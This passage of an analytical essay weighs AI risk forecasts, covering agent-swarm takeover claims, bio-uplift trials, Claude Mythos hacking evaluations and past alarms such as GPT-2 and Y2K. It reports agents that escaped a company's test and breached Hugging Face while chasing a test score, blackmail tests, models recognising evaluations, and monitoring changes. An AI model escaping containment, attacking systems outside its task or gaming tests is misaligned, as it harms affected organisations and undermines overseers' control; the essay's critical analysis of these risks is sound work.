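Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run such tests for years, but that models were now powerful enough for a failed test to reach real systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that state-backed and criminal hackers already use groups of agents to automate attacks. Continued improvement over the next year is therefore a safe assumption.

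It is much less certain that the improvement will be large enough. Woodward saw no wholly new hacking method in the July breach, though he thought the agents' persistence stood out. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Breaking into one company is weak evidence of being able to hold thousands of different networks at once while their owners try to take them back.

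A swarm would also need computers capable of running it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the best models need huge data centres and that few places in the world could host them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, answered that an agent could rent computing power from a company that did not know what it was hosting. Thickstun's objection is strongest if every hijacked machine has to run the model. The shortage of suitable hardware would matter less if a few agents in a data centre could direct ordinary malicious software on millions of machines, but cutting off that data centre would then leave the botnet without its controllers. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this dependence on computing power a "leash" that ordinary botnets never had.

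#### Misalignment stays the same

Amodei noted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's Pachocki warned in September that alignment was not keeping pace with capability. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) reject talk of rogue AI because, they argue, a language model extends whatever plot it has been set and cannot recognize when the plan has become absurd. If they are right, greater capability of the same kind will not cure the fault, so their argument unintentionally gives the forecast some support.

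However, improvement on Anthropic's original blackmail tests suggests that companies can train models to misbehave less, although newer models often recognize such tests. The forecast also has a gap, because the July agents were trying to raise a test score, and a persistent botnet is not an obvious way to do that. A swarm with the same kind of misalignment would need a task for which controlling many machines was useful.

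A person could instead supply the motive. Aguirre said that an AI system might have no clear reason to attack a hospital, but that a ransomware gang or a hostile government would. Sharp doubts that agents will ever have malicious designs of their own, and an attack directed by people would not require them. But this makes the forecast one about misuse, for which the July breach is much weaker evidence.

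#### Defences stay the same

This assumption is weakest for AI companies' own tests. After its agents escaped, OpenAI said it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions; previously it had judged each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard University was surprised that it had not done so before. Companies can make such changes within months, and the inquiries give them another reason to do so.

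Sharp's main objection is that AI leaders assume people will be "completely powerless" to intervene or to invent defences. That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts that attackers will become more capable but assumes nothing else will change. Defenders also have AI. Hugging Face used an openly available model to work out what had happened. But Amodei's wording is more careful than Sharp suggests, since he said the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

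The assumption is more realistic outside the AI industry. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to repair their software and build defences, so many will be little safer by September 2027. Better containment at AI companies would also do nothing about openly available models. Sabin reports that Anthropic has already seen malicious users switch to such models after running into Claude's safeguards.

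#### The damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars

The cost of a real takeover would easily reach this figure. The world economy produces very roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so losing a tenth of that for ten days would cost about $300 billion. The cost would be lower if much of the work were only delayed.

Serious damage is possible without a takeover of the internet. In 2024 a faulty update from one security firm unintentionally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software providers. Amodei's forecast therefore combines a credible claim about very costly attacks with a much more doubtful one about controlling the whole internet.

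The size of the forecast loss also limits which policies it can justify. The invented one-year pause described earlier cost $200 billion and prevented half of the expected loss. Against a $300 billion botnet, it would save at most $150 billion, less than its cost, even if the attack were certain. The invented reporting duty, which cost $100 million and prevented 1% of the loss, would break even if the attack had a probability of about 3%. Amodei was not proposing to halt development, and his argument also depends on larger dangers later. But the botnet alone would not justify drastic restrictions, so someone who wants them needs evidence for those larger dangers.

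### What to look for between March and September 2027

The forecast's window, six to twelve months from the essay, runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. Sharp complains that AI leaders' fears are "vague and unfalsifiable", citing earlier warnings by Amodei. This forecast is less vague and easier to test than most because it gives a date and a rough cost. Its main defect is the phrase "taking over the entire internet". Dhamani asked what that would mean in practice, and Amodei's forecast did not specify how many machines a swarm would have to control, or for how long.

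Each assumption nevertheless has consequences that people could check.

| Assumption | Expected if it is right | Expected if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In closed trials, agents keep control of large, varied networks for weeks while defenders try to remove them. | Agents break into single systems but lose them once defenders respond. |
| Misalignment | Agents attack systems outside their task about as often, per test, as in 2026. | Such attacks become rare even in realistic tests. |
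| Defences | Escapes still go unnoticed for days, and essential services remain easy to enter. | Companies stop escapes quickly, and widely used software providers repair flaws before attackers exploit them. |
| Damage | Single attacks run by agents spread across many organizations and cost tens of billions of dollars or more. | Attacks become more frequent, but each one stays local and repairable. |

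The number of reported incidents will be hard to interpret. Investigators and outside evaluators are now looking much harder, so reports could rise even as behaviour improves. The rate of incidents per thousand tests would be more useful, as long as the companies also published how many tests they ran.

The forecast is about an ability that might never be used, so a summer without a takeover would not refute it. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 20% chance of being right, and thinks that even if it is right, there is only a 10% chance of a takeover by September 2027. If no takeover happens by then, their estimate should fall only to about 18%. A good closed trial would be far more informative. If agents had an 80% chance of passing it when the forecast is right and a 5% chance when it is wrong, a pass would raise the estimate from 20% to 80%, and a failure would lower it to 5%.

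The prevention problem will make a quiet summer even harder to interpret. If companies slow down or greatly improve their security, Amodei can reasonably say that his warning helped. Recording now how fast models are improving and how well companies contain them, and checking both again next September, can limit this excuse. If models have kept improving at the same pace, containment is no better, and agents still cannot hold a large network against its defenders, the forecast was overstated.

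## Whether AI adds to dangers that already exist

Criminals built networks of hijacked machines long before AI agents existed, and they would continue even if every AI company closed. Restricting AI can remove only the danger that AI adds, called the marginal risk, so the value of a restriction depends on the size of that risk.

To measure marginal risk, researchers have two similar groups of people attempt the same task, one with AI and one without. Suppose 30 out of 100 people write a convincing fraudulent email with a chatbot's help. If 28 out of 100 similar people manage it with only a search engine, the chatbot accounts for two of the 30. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, since those who choose to use AI may be better at the task anyway. They should also record speed, because a chatbot whose emails are no more convincing than a person's could still lead to far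 more fraud if it writes them a hundred times faster.

### The six steps of the marginal risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the comparison into six steps. The steps were written for open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, but they work for any AI system.

1. Identify the threat: the harm, how someone would cause it, and what resources that person has.
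2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without the AI system.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that the AI system adds to the risk, after allowing for those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

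The same steps can lead to very different answers for different risks. Image-editing software had long allowed people to make fake sexual pictures of real individuals, but open models let people with no skill do it. Victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could run them first. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's Claude Mythos tested both assumptions two years later.

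The answer also depends on the baseline. If each of eight new models makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it, no single release adds much, but by the eighth, success is more than twice as likely as it was at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Comparing a new model with the previous one is reasonable when deciding whether to withhold it, since people would still have the previous one. To measure how much AI as a whole adds, researchers need a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

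### Written plans and computer-based tasks

Researchers have tested several times whether AI adds to biological dangers. In 2024 the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a mock biological attack, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 that year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Neither trial produced a statistically significant difference between participants with AI and those without it.

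Later trials found a larger effect from AI. In 2025 Anthropic compared people who used its Claude models to plan with people who had only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether non-experts could write workable laboratory instructions and described the test in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects many of these results, including the figures for RAND and Anthropic below.

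| Trial | Outcome | Effect of AI, compared with the internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 (15 teams) | Experts' scores for plans | No clear difference | P = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, 2024 (100 people) | Accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for experts, 0.25 for students | Not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Scores for plans | 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 with Sonnet 4 | Descriptive figures only |
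| AISI, 2025 (non-experts) | Odds of writing workable instructions | 4.7 times as high | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Computer-based tasks, 2026 (57 novices) | Share of correct answers | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it | Odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |

A P value of 0.64 means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as RAND's would occur by chance 64% of the time. RAND's teams used public models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial may have understated what a model without safeguards would add.

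AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported it as AI making success almost five times more likely. Suppose 20% of the people with only the internet succeeded, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175 to 1, or 54%, so people with AI would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The 2026 trial of 57 novices has the same problem. Its headline is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but the share of correct answers was only about three and a half times as high with AI.

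Brent and McKelvey (2025) took a more worried view in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. They relied on examples, which are evidence of what a model can do but not of how much it adds to other sources of help.

### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

A good written plan is of limited use to someone who cannot carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, giving 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with some safeguards switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human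 guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

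Other measures favoured AI. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

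Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), said the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but such scores were evidently a poor measure of how much a model helps novices. A novice may not know what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

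### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

A result of "no significant difference" does not show that AI makes no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would include the true value. Calculating a rough interval for the laboratory trial takes three steps.

1. Subtract one success rate from the other: 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.
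2. Calculate the standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by luck from one trial to another: √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points. The interval runs from about −9 to +6 points.

The upper end would mean that AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to almost 13%, nearly doubling it. This method is crude when so few people succeed, but Hong and colleagues used a better method, and their interval also includes a doubling.

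Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people finished than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

The result is still useful evidence against a large effect. If AI made no difference, a trial like this would find nothing about 95% of the time, but if AI tripled the odds, it would find nothing 27% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should now give the tripling a 22% chance. For a doubling, the same calculation lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%.

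### What newer models change

The novices began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. By December 2026 most of these models were about a year and a half old, and Anthropic had since announced newer ones in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 trial is even more out of date because it used GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

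Some evidence suggests that the age of the models matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do on a computer, before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

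Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial might well show a larger effect, though perhaps not as large as the 41% suggests, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work.

No published trial of this size has tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. A small trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, is a poor substitute. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam, a new AI model, or an existing open model called Kimi K3. The developer acknowledged that the trial was not statistically significant and that one participant's unusual result had affected it, but still concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working without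 AI.

In its September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but it was not certain.

### The claims about Claude Mythos

Trials with volunteers take months, but researchers can test an AI system's hacking ability directly and compare it with earlier systems. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was too powerful for general release. It instead gave a group of organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could use the model to find and repair flaws in critical software.

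Outside tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as a step up in a field already improving rapidly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test does not show that the model could take over a well-defended network.

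*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that pace, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

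Anthropic was soon not the only company with such a model. On 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the public release of a model of the same class, with safeguards.

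### Whether cheaper models could do the same

Some critics said that even small, cheap models could match the work Anthropic had showcased. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave such models the sections of code that contained the flaws Anthropic had presented, and they recovered much of the same analysis. According to The Decoder, all eight models he tested caught one of the main flaws. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such systems, but anyone with the code can repeat the test.

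Fort's test left out much of the work because someone had already found the right section of code. The security company Semgrep ran a harder test on the same flaw, described in its *Needles and haystacks*. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty part in 7 of 8 attempts, after first suggesting a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 did so in 2 and the best open model in 1. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty part, the leading companies' models all recognized the problem. Cheaper models were therefore much better at explaining a flaw someone had pointed out than at finding it, so Fort's result does not show that they could replace Mythos.

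The dispute matters for policy because withholding a model helps only while attackers have nothing equally good. AISI found that an open model from DeepSeek did about as well on hacking tasks as a Claude model released five months earlier. In 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones. AISI warned that this gap does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos. If the delay is about five months, withholding a model is worthwhile only when defenders use that time to fix their software.

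If cheap models can do the same work, a government would gain little by restricting one company's model and should spend more on defence. The marginal risk of each model would be smaller because attackers could use another, but the marginal risk of AI as a whole would be larger because so many people could use it. A critic who shows that Mythos was not unique therefore answers Anthropic's claim about one product but does not address the concern about automated hacking.

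Known incidents since April do not show how much harm AI has added. The Hugging Face breach came from a company's own test. Sabin reported that criminals and state-backed hackers use agents too, but investigators often cannot tell which tools an attacker used or whether the attack would have happened anyway. AI also helps defenders. In October, security researchers used it to find serious flaws in the web programming language PHP. Anthropic's restrictions and Project Glasswing's repairs may also have stopped some attacks, which would not appear among the known incidents.

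### Help to novices, help to experts or observed harm

People who draw opposite conclusions from this evidence often disagree about what to measure. Trials with novices test whether AI gives dangerous abilities to many more people, while trials with experts test whether it helps the few who are already close to success. AI can multiply novices' chance of success by more than experts' without adding more danger, because novices start with a lower chance.

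| Group | Expected successful attacks without AI | Effect of AI | Expected successful attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance | 0.01 | 5 times as likely to succeed | 0.05 |
| 20 experts, each with a 1 in 50 chance | 0.4 | 1.5 times as likely to succeed | 0.6 |

Here the experts add 0.2 attacks and the novices only 0.04, even though AI helps each novice far more. With 100,000 novices instead of 1,000, they would add 4 attacks. A trial can measure the multiples, but the number of people who would attempt an attack has to come from police and intelligence work.

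The evidence on experts is thinner than the evidence on novices. In a trial that Anthropic reported in spring 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, significantly more than the 0.37 averaged by those with only the internet, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise with expert teams. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were giving opinions about what would have happened without AI, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

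Help with planning may not carry over to experts' practical work either. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but gained less from it in the laboratory. AI may have the most effect on people with some training, rather than on novices or specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

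Even if a trial found that AI made novices much more likely to succeed at lab work, the danger would not increase by the same amount, because an attacker must also obtain materials and avoid being caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found novices five times as likely to succeed with AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double.

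Tracking observed harm avoids these extrapolations. It works fairly well for fraud and hacking, which happen often enough for investigators to notice a change, but poorly for biological attacks, which are rare. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from about 95% to about 90%. A government that relied on observed harm would almost certainly miss the change, so for biology it has to rely on trials.

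The METR article proposes running such trials about every six months, because four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. It also calls for pilot trials with expert teams, which are harder to recruit and need closer oversight. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about a fiftieth of the cost of the hypothetical reporting duty. Most of that was a fixed cost, so testing another model at the same time would add little.

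## What became of earlier alarms

Trials like these take months and cover one danger at a time, so people often judge a new warning by what became of the old ones. They reason that if most alarms about AI came to nothing, the next probably will too. This argument relies on a base rate, so it needs a fair count of past alarms. Someone who doubts the new warning can cite the year 2000 computer bug and leave out tobacco, while someone who believes it can credit precautions every time a predicted harm didn't happen. A fair count records what people predicted, what anyone did about it and what followed. It also allows for partial success, because a warning can be right about a harm but wrong about its date or size.

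### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, but published only the smallest version. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to produce misinformation, among other things, so it released them in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this approach as leaving time between releases to study the risks and benefits of successively larger versions. OpenAI published the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, nine months after the announcement.

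In the meantime, a Cornell University team asked people how credible GPT-2's text seemed. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

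The delay does not explain why the feared wave of AI misinformation did not appear, because anyone could download the full model once the delay ended, and there was still no such wave in the 2020 US election. The alarm about GPT-2 was therefore probably false, but it did little harm. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that AI researchers had no historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, so OpenAI was creating one. Creating an example is a good reason to practise a staged release, but it does not justify exaggerating the model's danger.

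OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable. The California Report has since described AI-enabled scams as a well-documented harm. It would be misleading to count the warning simply as false, because it was wrong about GPT-2 but at least partly right about its successors.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said AI was amplifying them. Many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) to mislead voters on a large scale.

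Kapoor and Narayanan checked this prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world, and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned version of it to read out his typed messages. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

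The best-known fake was a robocall in which President Biden seemed to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick.

WIRED's collection leaves out any fake that nobody recognized. Comparing AI fakes with "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, helps a little. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated ones in the 2024 US election. For AI fakes to have been equally common, at least six out of seven of them would have had to escape notice.

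The low cost of making fakes without AI is also only partly reassuring, because a fall from $300 to $1 could matter to someone making 10,000 fakes, even if it hardly matters to someone making one. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the difficult part is getting people to see and believe a fake, which AI does not make easier. Misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and crude fakes work well enough on them. They had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, which makes their explanation more credible than one invented afterwards.

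Fear of punishment may also have kept the number of fakes down. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. If penalties are part of the reason few fakes appeared, a government that repealed them because no harm had occurred could bring about that harm.

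The predicted flood of deepfakes did not arrive in 2024, but smaller effects are harder to rule out. PolitiFact quoted the researcher Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are a harder test because AI had two more years to improve. To compare them with 2024, researchers would need to collect cases the same way, count AI fakes against those made without AI again, and find out what voters saw and believed.

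### The European Union's labelling rules

Fear of deepfakes led the European Union to require, in its AI Act, that AI companies mark AI-generated content so that others can identify it. In August 2026, Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that the Act was "aimed at a threat that never really materialized" and would mostly hurt people who use AI properly.

Anthropic had just begun to watermark the text that Claude produces. The model slightly favours certain words, and anyone with the key can detect the pattern in a long enough passage. Masnick expects people who dislike AI to use such marks to accuse writers of cheating, even if the writers used AI only to edit their own work. Some of this risk comes from Anthropic's choices. The EU's code of practice does not require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated, but Anthropic marks such text worldwide.

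The quiet elections of 2024 support Masnick's argument, because the labelling duty did not yet apply and so cannot explain the calm. But they do not support his broader claim that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem". Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion was only about political misinformation, and they listed nonconsensual sexual images among AI's real dangers. A label would do little for the victims, who suffer even if everyone knows that the images are fake. It might help people recognize a fraudulent video, unless the criminals used a tool that adds no label. Since fears about elections no longer give much reason for the rule, its supporters need evidence that it prevents fraud or some other harm.

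### The withdrawn ransomware paper

Some alarms concern the present, so people can check them right away. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment. The paper came from the MIT Sloan School of Management, but two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells security products. That September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the exact figure, 80.83% of about 2,800 attacks, and assured readers that it "isn't theoretical".

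Other security specialists examined the paper in October. It cited advisories from the US cybersecurity agency as evidence, but none of them mentioned AI (Gooding, 2025, *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*). Techzine reported that the paper also referred to malware projects that had been inactive for years, and that the researchers had not made clear how they knew AI was involved. One critic complained that the paper counted every attack by a gang that used AI for anything at all. By that standard, a gang that carried out 100 attacks and used a chatbot to polish one ransom note would add 100 to the total. The school then withdrew the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

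The withdrawal does not show that criminals rarely use AI. The paper's figure should not change anyone's estimate of how often they do, because the paper could have reported 80% whether the true share was high or low. Articles such as Sivesind's should not change it either, since they copied the figure without measuring anything. Among past alarms, this one rested on bad evidence, but the danger may still have been real.

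### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An alarm can look false one day and partly true a few days later. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released urgent fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let attackers take control of a server without logging in. Many people feared mass attacks. Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been "mass hysteria".

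At first the fear looked exaggerated. Two days after the fixes came out, Greig (2026) wrote in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that dozens of experts knew of many attempted attacks but no successful ones. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Someone who assessed the fear that day might have recorded a false alarm.

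*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency issued an advisory that same day confirming that attackers were using the flaws. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and attacked targets in four countries. On 4 November, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) said the attack "ravages servers", a much stronger claim than the cases known in late October supported. By then, the predicted serious attacks had happened, but not the predicted mass attacks.

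### The prevention problem

The lack of mass attacks has at least two possible explanations: the flaws may have been too hard to exploit, or organizations may have installed the fixes in time. Sanabria, a security commentator, thought the world had "lucked out" so far because the flaws were tricky to use. But he also hoped the hype had helped security staff get the support they needed to install the fixes. If it did, this is an example of the prevention problem, because the alarm helped to prevent the attacks whose absence made it look false.

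It is easier to tell a false alarm from a danger that precautions averted when some places took precautions and others did not. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause serious failures in 5% of well-prepared places and 95% of unprepared ones, and would cause none anywhere if it were not real. A well-prepared place then has a 95% chance of avoiding serious failures if the danger is real and a 100% chance if it is not, so the absence of failures there is almost no evidence either way. In an unprepared place, the chance is only 5% if the danger is real, against 100% if it is not, so the absence of failures is strong evidence of a false alarm.

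For the PHP flaws, this means looking at servers that never received the fixes. If those servers remain unharmed after months on the open internet, the fixes probably were not what protected the patched ones. Attackers broke into the vulnerable decoys, which is some evidence that the fixes mattered.

### The year 2000 computer bug

The best-known attempt to solve the prevention problem this way concerns the year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted failures of power, transport and banking that would spread from one system to another. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending reached $500 billion.

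Other countries did much less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. The comparison is more useful because observers said in advance which countries were likely to have problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, a US Senate committee warned in September 1999 of possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year.

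When the date changed to 2000, computers produced hundreds of mostly minor faults around the world but no serious disruption, even in less prepared countries such as Italy. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" but still judged the American spending necessary. Goodwin's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* also defended the repairs. The table compares five explanations for the calm in less prepared countries.

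| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They depended less on computers. | This is plausible for very poor countries. | Italy had computers everywhere, and countries with older systems should have had more trouble. |
| They copied repairs that others had already worked out. | The Senate committee found that countries starting late could make repairs unexpectedly fast. | In the standard account, people had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. |
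| They spent more than critics thought. | The £1.6 million quoted for Italy covered only its co-ordination office, according to Goodwin. | Italy still started late and repaired only critical systems. |
| They hid their failures. | Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, though news services found many in some of them. | A long power cut or a banking collapse would be hard to hide. |
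| The danger was smaller than people feared. | Tests in late 1999 cut the predicted failure rate of chips built into equipment from 2–3% to 0.001%. | A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's said its tills would have stopped without repairs. |

The test results on chips are especially useful because they don't depend on comparing countries. Predictions of collapse relied heavily on these chips, which are inside everything from lifts to power stations and are very hard to replace. Before the date arrived, the tests lowered the chips' expected failure rate by a factor of at least 2,000. So the catastrophic version of the warning was overstated, and people could have known this by the end of 1999.

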